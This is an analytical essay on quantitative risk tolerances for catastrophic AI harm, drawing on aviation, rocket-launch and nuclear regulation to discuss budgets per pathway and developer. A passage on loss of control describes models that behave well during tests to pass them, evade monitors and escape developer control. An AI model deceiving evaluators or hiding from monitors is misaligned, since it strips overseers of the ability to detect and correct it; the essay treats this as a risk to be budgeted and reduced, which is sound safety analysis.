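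Anthropic has since replaced the policy that the assessors scored. Version 3, released in February 2026, removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally, and Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length in public. The older version already had a clause under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protections, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. Under rules like these, the risk a company accepts depends on how careless its competitors are, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed total.

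An overall tolerance also requires adding up the risks. Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that developers decide whether to accept each risk separately, and often don't state explicitly how the risks combine. It isn't clear whether a single unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. Some harms are also hard to put on one scale, since a total that covers deaths, stolen money and lost privacy requires deciding how much each counts relative to the others.

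### Per year, per model or per hour of use?

A tolerance also needs a unit, and the choice of unit can matter as much as the number. If the yearly probability of a catastrophe is a constant *p*, the probability of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A limit of 1 in 10,000 per year therefore allows a probability of 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, over 50 years.

| Yearly limit | Over 10 years | Over 50 years |
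|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 4.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 39% |
| 1 in 10 | 65% | 99.5% |

Building engineers are used to this conversion. According to Zamalloa-Chion, the European standard for ordinary homes and offices allows a probability of failure of about 1.3 in a million over one year, or 70 in a million over 50 years.

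People who discuss AI often leave out the time period. The article that contains Russell's nuclear comparison quotes two estimates of the probability that AI causes catastrophic harm to humanity, neither with a time period: 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 10% from Google's, Sundar Pichai. Russell then concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Given his own limits, this implies a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 1,000, or roughly 10% over a century. If Pichai's 10% referred to the next decade instead, the yearly risk would be about 1% and Russell's multiples would be ten times too low.

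The table assumes a constant risk, which may be wrong for AI. Suppose the danger is concentrated in a single year, when it reaches 0.3%, and is negligible afterwards. The risk in that year would be thirty times a limit of 1 in 10,000, although the total over 50 years would be lower than the 0.5% that the limit permits. A regulator who cares about the whole period might prefer a risk budget for several decades, but unlike a yearly limit, that would let a company use most of the budget now and promise to be careful later.

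Aviation limits accidents per flight hour, so the number it tolerates grows with the amount of flying. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a limit per hour of use or per question answered. This could work for harms that users cause or suffer, but it would miss others. Campos and colleagues point out that an aircraft becomes dangerous when it starts flying, whereas people could lose control of an AI system while it is still in training. Someone could also steal a model before it has any customers. In both cases there are no hours of use, so a limit per hour would allow no risk, but companies would more likely leave these risks out of the calculation.

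A limit per model would suit companies, because they decide on releases one model at a time. But if developers release 20 frontier models a year and each carries a 1-in-10,000 yearly risk, one year's releases add up to 0.2% to the total yearly risk, and the total is higher if older models remain in use. A company could also split a product into several models and get an allowance for each. A limit per developer has a similar problem, because every new company adds to the total unless someone divides a fixed amount among all developers.

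Koessler and colleagues suggest a period of 12 months, which fits the business calendar and is easier to assess than a longer one. One drawback they note is that developing a biological weapon can take several years. If a model gives a group crucial help in March and the attack comes three years later, an estimate that ends in December would miss the attack. A regulator could avoid this by counting the harm in the year the company released the model, however late it occurs.

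The tolerance also has to specify which harms count. The US nuclear safety goals cover individuals within one mile of a plant and the population within 50 miles. AI companies serve customers everywhere, so Koessler and colleagues think an AI limit may have to cover the whole world. They also suggest that the limit could include only direct effects, such as an attack by someone who misused a model, and not indirect ones, such as harm to workers who lost their jobs to AI. For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, they would usually count only the increase that AI causes. They would measure it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is many more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

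### Who should choose the number?

Koessler et al. and Campos et al. agree that regulators should ideally set the tolerance. Most of the people who would suffer from an AI catastrophe are not customers or shareholders of the company responsible, so a company that sets its own limit decides how much danger to impose on others while keeping much of the profit. Campos et al. add that the process should be democratically legitimate, and point to aviation, where the FAA sets the limit and manufacturers have to meet it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission consulted the public before it adopted its safety goals in the 1980s.

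Until regulators act, both teams want companies to choose limits themselves. Campos and colleagues also want the companies to document their limits for transparency, consult the public, and justify any large departure from other industries' norms, for instance with a detailed cost-benefit analysis. This would be a considerable change, since almost all the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on seeking outside guidance about their tolerance.

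If a company publishes its risk tolerance, outsiders can notice when the company later raises it. But one company's tolerance can't serve as a tolerance for AI as a whole, because no company controls what the others do. A national regulator has a milder version of the same problem. The FAA can keep an unsafe aircraft out of American airspace, but a regulator in one country can't prevent a pandemic that begins with a model developed in another.

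### Weighing the benefits

A limit on harm alone seems to ignore AI's benefits. Suppose that AI carried a 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of extinction, which is 800,000 expected deaths a year among people now alive, but also led to medicines that saved a million lives a year. Anyone who compared only expected deaths with lives saved would accept the risk, although it is 10,000 times Russell's limit. Someone who also counted the generations that would never be born would probably reject it. Koessler and colleagues list the value of future generations among the judgements that make it hard to agree on an acceptable level of risk.

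They reply that benefits should be considered when setting the limit, and that greater benefits justify a looser one. Maritime regulators have tried to do this systematically. They estimated aviation's benefit per death caused, using airlines' revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue doesn't capture benefits such as a fundamental scientific discovery. Ziosi and colleagues consider the whole method poorly suited to decisions where safety is critical and uncertainty is high.

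Many industries use two limits, which reduces the need to put a price on everything. In the British nuclear industry, the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The cost of safety measures affects how far below the upper limit the operator must go, but it can't excuse exceeding that limit. Critics call the rule vague and say it can stifle innovation. If the rule were applied to AI, someone would still have to choose the upper limit.

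### Rewarding low estimates

A company is more likely to produce a low risk estimate when it stands to gain more from one. Zamalloa-Chion fears "clever arguments from AI labs" that the chance of doom is one in ten billion, and regulations that invite such arguments. A very strict overall tolerance makes this worse, because a company can't show by testing that a risk is as low as 1 in 100 million. It can only show that it meets the limit through a chain of assumptions, which it can choose itself.

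Koessler and colleagues would have regulators check the companies' estimates and, where necessary, make their own, or require companies to bring in several outside assessors. Regulators would need expertise for this, as well as information about a model that only its developer has. But regulators also know things that companies don't, such as what intelligence agencies have learned about people who might want to misuse a model.

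The incentive would remain without the number, because companies can adjust capability thresholds too. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds.

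## How could the tolerance be split among pathways and developers?

An example of how to divide an overall tolerance for AI risk has to start from an invented number, and none of the figures here are estimates of the real risk. Suppose a regulator wants the probability of an AI catastrophe, meaning an event that kills at least a million people, to be no higher than 1 in 10,000 per year. It holds back 40% of that as a reserve for pathways nobody has listed. The remaining 6 in 100,000 has to cover three pathways: engineered pandemics, attacks on infrastructure such as power grids, and loss of control, in which an AI system itself causes the catastrophe by pursuing goals its developers never intended.

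Proposals for AI give the regulator little help in setting the shares. Campos and colleagues leave that decision to a developer's experts and provide no formula. *CENTRY* divides a total among the components of a system rather than among pathways.

### Equal, proportional or cheapest

The simplest rule gives each pathway an equal share, which is 2 in 100,000 per year. The British aviation authority did the same with its hundred failure conditions. The regulator needs only a list of pathways to apply this rule.

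Another rule is to set the shares in proportion to present risk. Suppose the yearly probability of a catastrophe is now 3 in 1,000 from engineered pandemics, 2 in 1,000 from attacks on infrastructure and 1 in 1,000 from loss of control. The sum, 6 in 1,000, is a hundred times what the regulator will accept, so each pathway has to become a hundred times less likely. This gives budgets of 3, 2 and 1 in 100,000. The rule requires the same relative improvement for every pathway, however hard it is to achieve. It also gives the largest budget to the pathway that is most dangerous today, and overestimating a pathway's present risk increases its budget.

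The regulator could instead look for the split that meets the total at the lowest cost. To do this, it needs to know how the cost of safety grows as the risk falls. A convenient assumption is that lowering a pathway's yearly probability from its present value *q* to *p* costs *c* ln(*q*/*p*), where ln is the natural logarithm and *c* measures how hard the pathway is to control. Every halving of the probability then costs the same, about 0.69*c*. This would be roughly true if developers made a pathway safer by adding independent layers of protection that each cost the same and stopped half of the catastrophes that got past the others.

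Let *B* be the 6 in 100,000 available for the listed pathways. The problem is then to minimise

*c*₁ ln(*q*₁/*p*₁) + *c*₂ ln(*q*₂/*p*₂) + *c*₃ ln(*q*₃/*p*₃), subject to *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ = *B*.

Reducing *p*ᵢ by a further small amount *d* costs about *c*ᵢ*d*/*p*ᵢ. If the ratio *c*/*p* is higher for one pathway than for another, the regulator can loosen the first budget by *d* and tighten the second by *d*. The total risk stays the same and the total cost falls. The cost is therefore at its lowest when *c*/*p* is the same for every pathway, which means that the budgets are proportional to the costs:

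*p*ᵢ = *B* × *c*ᵢ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃)

If *c* is $1 billion a year for engineered pandemics, $2 billion for attacks on infrastructure and $3 billion for loss of control, the budgets are 10, 20 and 30 in a million. This split costs less than giving each pathway an equal share of 20 in a million. Starting from equal shares, raising the budget for loss of control from 20 to 21 in a million saves about $146 million, while lowering the budget for pandemics from 20 to 19 costs about $51 million. Further shifts keep saving money until the budget for pandemics reaches 10 and the budget for loss of control reaches 30.

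| Rule | Engineered pandemics | Attacks on infrastructure | Loss of control | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | $26.0 billion |
| In proportion to present risk | 3 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $27.6 billion |
| Least total cost | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | $25.4 billion |

The present probabilities affect how much everyone has to spend, but they don't affect the least-cost shares unless a pathway's present risk is already below the budget that the formula gives it. If loss of control now had a probability of 1 in 100,000, it would need no spending and would keep that figure as its budget. The other two pathways would then divide the remaining 5 in 100,000.

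Equal shares cost only 2% more than the cheapest split, because a logarithm changes slowly. Even if one pathway were ten times as expensive to control as either of the others, the cheapest split would save only about 13% over equal shares. The formula is also a guess. Developers will probably use the cheapest safeguards first, so later halvings may cost more than earlier ones, and a single technical discovery could make a difficult pathway easy to control. If real costs are anything like the formula, the regulator loses little by choosing a rule for other reasons, such as fairness or how easily companies can manipulate it.

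### Letting the hardest danger keep the most

Under the least-cost rule, the danger that is hardest to control keeps the largest share of the risk. That danger, loss of control, still receives the most money, $10.5 billion of the $25.4 billion, and its probability still has to fall by a factor of 33, so the larger share is not a reward for being intractable. The pathway makes no difference to someone who might die in a catastrophe, and the total risk is the same under every rule. The regulator could also use the savings from the least-cost rule to lower that total.

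That defence assumes that all the catastrophes are equally bad, but they probably aren't. An attack on power grids might kill a million people and a loss of control might kill everyone. A budget written as a probability doesn't reflect that difference, so the regulator can limit expected harm instead. The least-cost rule then sets each probability in proportion to the cost of control divided by the harm. If a loss of control would kill ten times as many people as either of the other catastrophes, its budget falls from 3 in 100,000 to 3 in a million, while the other two stay at 1 and 2 in 100,000. Each pathway's share of the expected harm is still proportional to its cost of control, but the worst catastrophe is no longer the most likely one.

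The rule can also be unfair, because companies pay for safeguards while the public bears the remaining risk. This gives a company a reason to exaggerate how expensive its safeguards would be. The rule also treats present costs as fixed. Loss of control may be expensive to prevent mainly because nobody has yet found a reliable method, and a generous risk budget makes finding one less urgent. A regulator worried about this could announce that the budget will shrink every few years.

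### Adding pathways, multiplying steps

All three rules rely on adding up the pathways' probabilities, although the pathways are not independent. Thieves who stole one model's weights might use them to design a pathogen and to attack a power grid. For any two events *A* and *B*,

P(*A* or *B*) = P(*A*) + P(*B*) − P(*A* and *B*).

The last term is never negative, so leaving it out can make the total too high but never too low. Suppose pandemics and attacks on infrastructure each have a yearly probability of 2 in 100,000. If both catastrophes always followed from the same theft, the chance of at least one would be 2 in 100,000. If they never happened in the same year, it would be 4 in 100,000. The sum is 4 in 100,000 either way, which is cautious in the first case and exact in the second.

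This guarantee holds only if the probability for each pathway includes every way it can begin, including as a result of another catastrophe. If an assessor estimates the chance of a pandemic on the assumption that hospitals and laboratories have electricity, the estimate leaves out pandemics that follow an attack on the grid, and the sum can be too low. Even with complete estimates, a shared cause makes two catastrophes more likely to happen together. This doesn't change the expected number of catastrophes, but a pandemic during a long blackout could kill far more people than the two would separately.

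Inside a pathway, the probabilities multiply, and a shared cause can be as dangerous as it was for the aircraft's two hydraulic pumps. Suppose that in 1 year in 500, a developer trains a model that would try to escape human control. Safety tests miss such a model 1 time in 10, and so does the monitoring of its behaviour once it is in use. If the two checks fail independently, the probability of losing control is

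1/500 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 2 in 100,000,

which is exactly the budget under equal shares. But a model that can behave well during tests in order to pass them may also be good at hiding from a monitor. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If the monitor misses half of the models that have fooled the tests, the probability rises to

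1/500 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 1 in 10,000.

This single pathway then uses up the regulator's overall tolerance, including the reserve, although each check on its own is as reliable as before. The calculation should use the second check's failure rate among the models that passed the first. A developer can estimate that rate only by testing the monitor on models that have already deceived the safety tests.

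### How many pathways are there?

If every pathway gets an equal share, the budget for a danger depends on how finely the list divides it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, examines six types of risk and counts sudden and gradual loss of control separately. If the regulator did the same and left the other pathways alone, it would have four pathways with 1.5 in 100,000 each. The combined budget for loss of control would rise from 2 to 3 in 100,000, and the budget for engineered pandemics would fall by a quarter, even though the dangers had not changed.

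Chin's full list also includes environmental and geopolitical risk, and puts biological weapons in one category with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Dividing the 6 in 100,000 equally among these six types would give each 1 in 100,000, and engineered pandemics would share their 1 in 100,000 with nerve gas and nuclear weapons. Chin observes that the categories used in the literature seem fairly subjective. A company could argue that one kind of danger should count as two in order to get a larger share of the tolerance for it.

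Shares in proportion to present risk avoid this problem, provided that the parts don't overlap. If a pathway with a present risk of 1 in 1,000 is split into a sudden form at 0.6 in 1,000 and a gradual form at 0.4 in 1,000, the two new budgets add up to the old one. The least-cost rule avoids the problem only if the costs of the parts also add up to the cost of the whole. A regulator could easily count a cost twice, because the same safeguard might reduce both forms of the danger. If the regulator counted the full $3 billion for each form, loss of control would get a budget of 4 in 100,000 instead of 3 in 100,000.

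A regulator that prefers equal shares could first divide the tolerance equally among a few broad groups, then divide each group's share among the pathways within it. Splitting loss of control into separate forms would then give each form 1 in 100,000 and leave the pandemic budget unchanged. The choice of groups would still be arbitrary, but companies would gain nothing by subdividing them.

### A regulator that gave up fixed shares

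The old US rules for commercial rocket launches show how awkward fixed shares can become. In 1999 the FAA adopted a US Air Force limit of 30 in a million for the expected number of people seriously injured or killed per launch, and applied it to debris alone. It then proposed that the same limit cover debris, toxic release and blast pressure together. According to the FAA's 2014 proposal to change the rules, commenters objected that this was too strict. The FAA thought a single limit would be ideal, but it had no historical data to justify a higher one. In 2006 it instead gave each hazard its own limit of 30 in a million, which tripled the total it had originally proposed.

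The separate limits could also allow a riskier launch while forbidding a safer one. The FAA pointed out that a rocket with a risk of 30 in a million from each of the three hazards could launch, for a total of 90 in a million. A rocket with 31 in a million from debris and nothing from the other two could not, although its total risk was about a third as high. The FAA explained that what matters is how many people a launch could seriously injure, not which hazard injures them.

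In 2012, a SpaceX mission to the International Space Station needed a waiver from the FAA because its estimated debris risk was between 98 and 121 in a million, although its toxic risk was below 10 in a million and its blast risk was practically zero. By 2014, the FAA had needed to waive the collective limits for every commercial mission to the station. The Air Force, after more than 5,000 launches, and NASA, after about 129, had both switched in 2010 to a combined limit of 100 in a million.

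The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) adopted that figure as a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for the three hazards together. An operator could now accept more risk from debris if its rocket posed little danger from toxic gas or blast. This let the operator, instead of the regulator, choose the cheapest split for each rocket. The current rule, in eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* (an online copy of US regulations), still combines the three hazards.

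The FAA once thought it couldn't add these hazards together, because they injure people in different ways and because cautious assumptions for one conflict with cautious assumptions for another. For example, a cautious analyst would assume that everyone is indoors near windows when estimating harm from blast pressure, but that some people are outside when estimating harm from toxic gas. By 2014, the FAA had an answer to both problems. It counted only injuries that rank as serious or worse on a standard medical scale, whatever their cause, and it encouraged operators to use realistic assumptions instead of cautious ones.

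Even so, the estimates were rough, and the FAA wrote the limit with one significant digit. An estimate of up to 149 in a million therefore rounds down to 1 in 10,000 and passes. ACTA, a launch-risk analysis company, objected that this effectively raised the limit to 50% above Air Force and NASA practice. The FAA replied that the difference between 100 and 149 in a million was smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. For one early SpaceX flight, two equally valid methods had produced failure probabilities that differed by about 40%. The FAA's reply is reasonable for any single estimate, but ACTA was also right that the rule allows launches with a higher estimated risk.

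The FAA did keep a separate limit on the risk to any individual, generally 1 in a million for each hazard, so an operator can't meet the collective limit by concentrating the danger on a few people who live near the launch site. It also gave launch and reentry, which had shared a limit, separate limits of 1 in 10,000 each. It had once rejected separate limits because they would have doubled the permitted total. In 2016, it reasoned that launch and reentry are separate events, since an operator can check a vehicle's condition in orbit before deciding whether to bring it down.

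An AI regulator could do the same and set one limit of 6 in 100,000 for all the listed pathways. But the FAA's reform depended on comparable estimates for all three hazards and thousands of launches to learn from. Loss of control is the least understood AI pathway, and estimates of its risk are much less reliable than estimates of falling debris. Under a combined limit, a company that wrongly put its loss-of-control risk near zero could use the allowance this seemed to free up for a more dangerous biology model. Fixed shares waste some money, but under them the same mistake would not loosen the limits on pandemics or any other pathway.

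### Five developers, then a sixth

The regulator also has to divide each pathway budget among the developers, because a separate limit for each one would let the total allowed risk grow with every new company. If there are five developers, equal shares of the annual budget of 2 in 100,000 for engineered pandemics are 4 in a million each.

The real number of developers is larger. Equal shares for the 12 companies whose safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored would be about 1.7 in a million each. Some companies' models are also more dangerous than others', so an equal split might give a firm with a less capable model an allowance it will never need, while a firm with a much more capable one struggles to stay within the same limit.

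Letting the companies trade their allowances would apply the least-cost rule without requiring the regulator to know anyone's costs, because a company that could reduce its risk cheaply would sell part of its share to one that couldn't. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes such a market for the computation that companies use to serve consumers, with the aim of making AI more efficient. The proposal does not cover catastrophic risk, which would be much harder to trade. A regulator can measure computation, but it would have to rely largely on the companies' own estimates of risk, and the chance to sell allowances would give them another reason to underestimate it.

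If a sixth company enters the market and gets 4 in a million like the others, the pathway's total rises to 24 in a million, 20% over the budget. The regulator could divide the budget again, but everyone's share would fall to 3.3 in a million, and a company that was within its limit might have to add safeguards or withdraw a model because a competitor entered. If the newcomer instead gets nothing until another company leaves or sells its share, the law protects the established companies from competition, and a company with better safety methods might be unable to enter. The regulator could also set aside part of the budget for newcomers from the start, but the existing companies would then have stricter limits even before anyone new arrived.

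It is also unclear who counts as a developer. Ziosi and colleagues note that frontier AI blurs the roles of producer, provider and user, because companies adapt one another's models for new purposes, and that standards give little guidance on where one organisation's responsibility ends. If one firm trains a model and another gives it specialised knowledge of virology, the regulator has to decide which firm's limit of 4 in a million the resulting risk counts against. Counting it against both limits would be safe, for the same reason that adding overlapping pathways is safe, but it would discourage companies from building on each other's work. If each firm could assign the risk to the other, it would not be counted at all.

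### Models that nobody can recall

Sharing a yearly budget is harder still when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own computers and remove its safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* contrasts this with a closed model, which its provider can quickly withdraw. If a developer discovers that a closed model is riskier than it thought, it can get back within its budget by switching the model off. It can't do this with an open model once people have copied the weights.

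An open release therefore uses part of the budget in every later year. Suppose a developer with a share of 4 in a million publishes one model a year, and each adds 1 in a million to the yearly probability of an engineered pandemic. After four releases, the developer's whole share is used up every year, even if it publishes nothing more. This may overstate the problem, because a terrorist with access to the newest model has little use for the older ones, and better defences against pandemics could reduce the risk from all of them. But the risk can also grow after a release, as people find ways to extend the model or connect it to new tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that comparing an open model with others at the time of release doesn't settle how much harm it could cause later. It recommends new tests whenever a model's training, tools or form of release changes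 materially.

A regulator could count an open release's expected risk over several years against the developer's share of the tolerance, or require a larger safety margin. Either way, an open release would use up more of that share than a closed service with the same abilities. Supporters of open models would object that a limit on harm ignores the benefit of letting outsiders study and improve them. The theft of a closed model's weights would create much the same problem as an open release, except that the developer would not have chosen it.

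### Judging a model by what it adds

Companies often assess marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline, and by that measure these shares look too strict. If a rival's model can already help a terrorist design a pathogen, a second model with the same ability may add very little risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that this practice is becoming more common and describes it as sensible in general. Some companies have started to use their competitors' models as the baseline, which is the reasoning behind OpenAI's clause about competitors with weaker safeguards.

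One good reason to look at added risk is that a company controls only its own decisions, so it makes sense to ask what difference holding a model back would make. Holding back a model that adds no risk sacrifices its benefits without making anyone safer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* makes this argument for open models that only reproduce what people can already get cheaply elsewhere, though it adds that most evaluations don't compare models systematically with such alternatives. Added risk is also easier to measure than total risk, as GovAI notes. An experimenter can give one group a model and another group only a search engine, and compare how far they get, without knowing how many terrorists there are.

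Ziosi and colleagues mention a similar comparison in European transport regulation, where one principle requires a new system to be, overall, at least as safe as the best existing ones. Applied consistently, this principle keeps the risk from rising, whereas a rule that allows each new AI model to add a little lets the risk build up.

Suppose a rule lets each release add at most 1 in a million to the yearly probability of an engineered pandemic, compared with the models already available. Five developers who each release two models a year could add 10 in a million in the first year. Without any developer breaking the rule, they could use the entire pathway budget of 20 in a million by the end of the second year, and the pathway alone could equal the overall tolerance after ten years. If the rule instead allowed each model to be 10% more dangerous than the last, the risk would grow exponentially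 and pass ten times its original level after 25 releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns of this exponential growth and argues that a developer should never justify an open release by comparing it with its own previous one.

The drift comes from the moving baseline, and a company can measure added risk against a fixed one instead. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world without modern AI, for example one with only the technology of 2023, from comparisons with the most dangerous models now available. It finds that developers' policies are inconsistent about which comparison they use. With a fixed baseline, the increases in risk from successive models remain visible, and a regulator can compare them with a budget. *AI Cap-and-Trade* describes an equivalent problem in markets for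 pollution permits. If a scheme gives companies credits relative to a baseline but doesn't cap the total, total emissions can rise as the economy grows.

If each developer measures the risk its model adds to that from rivals' models, the total can leave out real risk. Suppose that two companies publish equally capable models, and that either one alone would raise the yearly probability of a pandemic by 4 in a million. Terrorists need only one of them, so both together also raise it by 4 in a million. Each company can truthfully report that its model adds nothing given the other's, so the reported total is zero. Against a fixed baseline, each company would report 4 in a million. The sum of 8 in a million would be too high, but an overestimate can't hide a breach of the budget.

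The same problem arises when the risks are large and independent. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs*, a forum post that attacks the concept, suggests that with three to ten frontier developers, the added risk from each should be only three to ten times lower than the total. The reply gives the example of three developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster would then be 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%. With one developer removed, it would be 96%, so each adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirty-first of the total. A company that is 80% likely to cause a disaster could therefore describe its contribution as modest. At the probabilities in the regulator's example, independent risks overlap so little that this effect is negligible.

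How far a rival's model can justify weaker safeguards therefore depends on the pathway. For misuse, two models can be substitutes, because an attacker may need only one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling (2025)* estimates the risk of each scenario first without language models and then with them, but notes that loss of control has no such baseline, since without AI there would be nothing to lose control of. A rival's badly controlled model doesn't make a developer's own model any less likely to escape. If five developers each run a 4 in a million risk of losing control, the total is very close to 20 in a million, and a developer that relaxes its safeguards because a competitor has done so adds its own risk to the competitor's.

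## How does a limit on harm become a limit on an intermediate state?

A yearly budget of 2 in 100,000 for catastrophes from loss of control allows one catastrophe in 50,000 years on average, which is far too few to count. As with the fires in the block of flats, a regulator can limit an intermediate state instead, by dividing the pathway budget *b* by the conditional probability of harm *c*:

P(state) ≤ *b* / *c*.

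Suppose the state is an AI system escaping its developer's control. If half of such escapes would end in catastrophe, the limit is 0.00002 / 0.5, or 4 in 100,000 per year, which is one escape in 25,000 years. If only one in a hundred would end in catastrophe, the limit is 2 in 1,000 per year, or one escape in 500 years. The same budget therefore allows 50 times as many escapes in the second case. Estimating *c* influences the limit as much as setting the budget does.

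Experts may not know which value of *c* is right. If they consider 0.5 and 0.01 equally likely, the risk depends on the average, 0.255, so the correct limit is 0.00002 / 0.255, or about 8 in 100,000 per year. Averaging the two limits calculated from each value would instead give about 1 in 1,000 per year, which would allow 13 times the budgeted risk. When estimates of *c* differ this much, the most pessimistic one largely determines the limit.

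### From deaths to a damaged core

US nuclear regulation has the best-documented example of this conversion. In 1986, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two goals for the health risk from a nuclear plant. The risk that a reactor accident promptly kills someone living nearby should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. The risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in August 2025, explains that the commission considered 0.1% low enough that people near a plant would have no special concern.

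The numerical goals are 5 in 10 million per year for early deaths, averaged over people within a mile of the plant, and 2 in a million per year for cancer deaths, averaged over people within ten miles. Since each goal is 0.1% of the risk from other causes, those other risks must be about 1 in 2,000 per year for accidents and 1 in 500 per year for cancer.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels of analysis that engineers use to estimate a nuclear plant's risks. Level 1 estimates how often the reactor core is damaged. Level 2 estimates how likely the containment, the structure around the reactor, is to fail and let radioactive material out. Level 3 estimates what the release does to people and the environment. A regulator that sets a limit on the result of Level 1 or Level 2 can skip the later levels for routine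 decisions.

Under the NRC's limits, core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. A large early release, one that occurs before people nearby can evacuate, should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years. The table compares these limits with the health goals.

| | Early deaths | Cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk from other causes | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 |
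| Health goal (0.1% of that) | 5 in 10 million | 2 in a million |
| Intermediate state | Large early release | Core damage |
| Limit on the state, per reactor-year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Highest *c* at which the limit is strict enough | 5% | 2% |

The last row is the health goal divided by the limit on the state. It shows the most dangerous the state could be without breaking the goal, not an estimate of how dangerous it is. If a large early release gave the average person within a mile a 5% chance of dying, a plant at the release limit would exactly meet the goal for early deaths. If the chance were 10%, the plant's risk would be twice the goal.

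The two limits also fit each other. In 1990 the commission accepted a target of at most a 1-in-10 chance that the containment fails once the core is damaged, for an improved generation of conventional reactors. The whole chain for early deaths is then

1/10,000 (core damage) × 1/10 (containment fails) × 1/20 (death) = 5 in 10 million.

### The limit came before the calculation

The figure of 1 in 10,000 predates the final health goals, and the NRC did not obtain it by dividing one of them by a conditional probability. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards proposed 1 in 10,000 for large-scale melting of the fuel. The committee doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower frequency with high confidence, given earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures, so it added a separate limit on the chance of a large release after a melt. In 1981, an industry group, the Atomic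 Industrial Forum, suggested the same 1 in 10,000 so that an accident as serious as Three Mile Island would happen only once in several decades.

The commission left the core-melt figure out of its 1986 policy, then described it in 1990 as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark". The release limit of 1 in 100,000 came closer to being derived from a limit on harm. According to the NRC, staff in 1997 used existing risk studies to estimate how rare a large early release had to be to meet the goal for early deaths without excessive caution. The NRC started with a limit on core damage that engineers thought they could show a plant met, and later established how it related to the risk of death. An AI regulator could work in the same order, as long as it also established how its limit related to the risk of harm.

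An earlier attempt shows what can happen when a regulator sets the limit without knowing *c*. The 1986 policy also proposed that a "large release" should occur less than once in a million reactor-years, but didn't define "large". Calculations for the NRC produced many possible definitions, depending on which features of a release seemed important. Staff proposed that "large" should mean any release that could cause at least one early death outside the plant. In 1993 they concluded that a limit of one in a million would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals under every definition, and the commission let them stop working on one.

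The mismatch follows from the formula, because a limit of one in a million on large releases would be only as strict as the goal for early deaths if a large release gave the average person within a mile a 50% chance of dying. A release just big enough to kill one person would leave nearly everyone else within that mile alive. The staff had tried to combine a very low frequency with a state that was only occasionally fatal, and had almost created a new and much stricter safety policy by accident.

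### A benchmark that has barely changed

In 1990 the commission decided not to make the numerical objectives a condition for a licence, because the uncertainties in risk estimates were too large. It uses them mainly to judge whether the regulations as a whole are strict enough. They also matter when an operator wants to change a plant. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's guidance on such changes, the operator of a plant with an estimated core damage frequency above 1 in 10,000, or a large early release frequency above 1 in 100,000, should propose only changes that lower that frequency or leave it the same.

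As of August 2025, the policy statement had not changed since 1986. In 2001, the commission rejected a revision that would have written both limits into the statement. Manufacturers of newer reactors aimed for core damage less than once in 100,000 reactor-years, and the commission applauded this but declined to require it.

Most of the pressure for change comes from new types of reactor, which the old intermediate states may not suit. The NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure* (2007) set out a possible alternative to the existing licensing rules for future plants. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) describes a later proposal, Part 53, that would use a comprehensive measure of risk and apply to any reactor technology. The commission had already accepted in 1990 that limits on intermediate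 states might differ between classes of reactor, because some designs contain radioactive material differently. AI developers change their designs much more often than reactor manufacturers do.

The NRC's goals are also narrower than an overall tolerance for AI risk would be. They limit the danger to a person who lives near a plant, not the number of deaths in the whole country, so a hundred new plants could all meet them while the national total rose. The example therefore supports converting a limit on harm into a limit on an intermediate state, but not dividing one total among many sources. The closest thing to a pathway budget in this history is a principle the advisory committee supported in 1985, that no single issue or type of accident should account for more than about 10% of any numerical objective.

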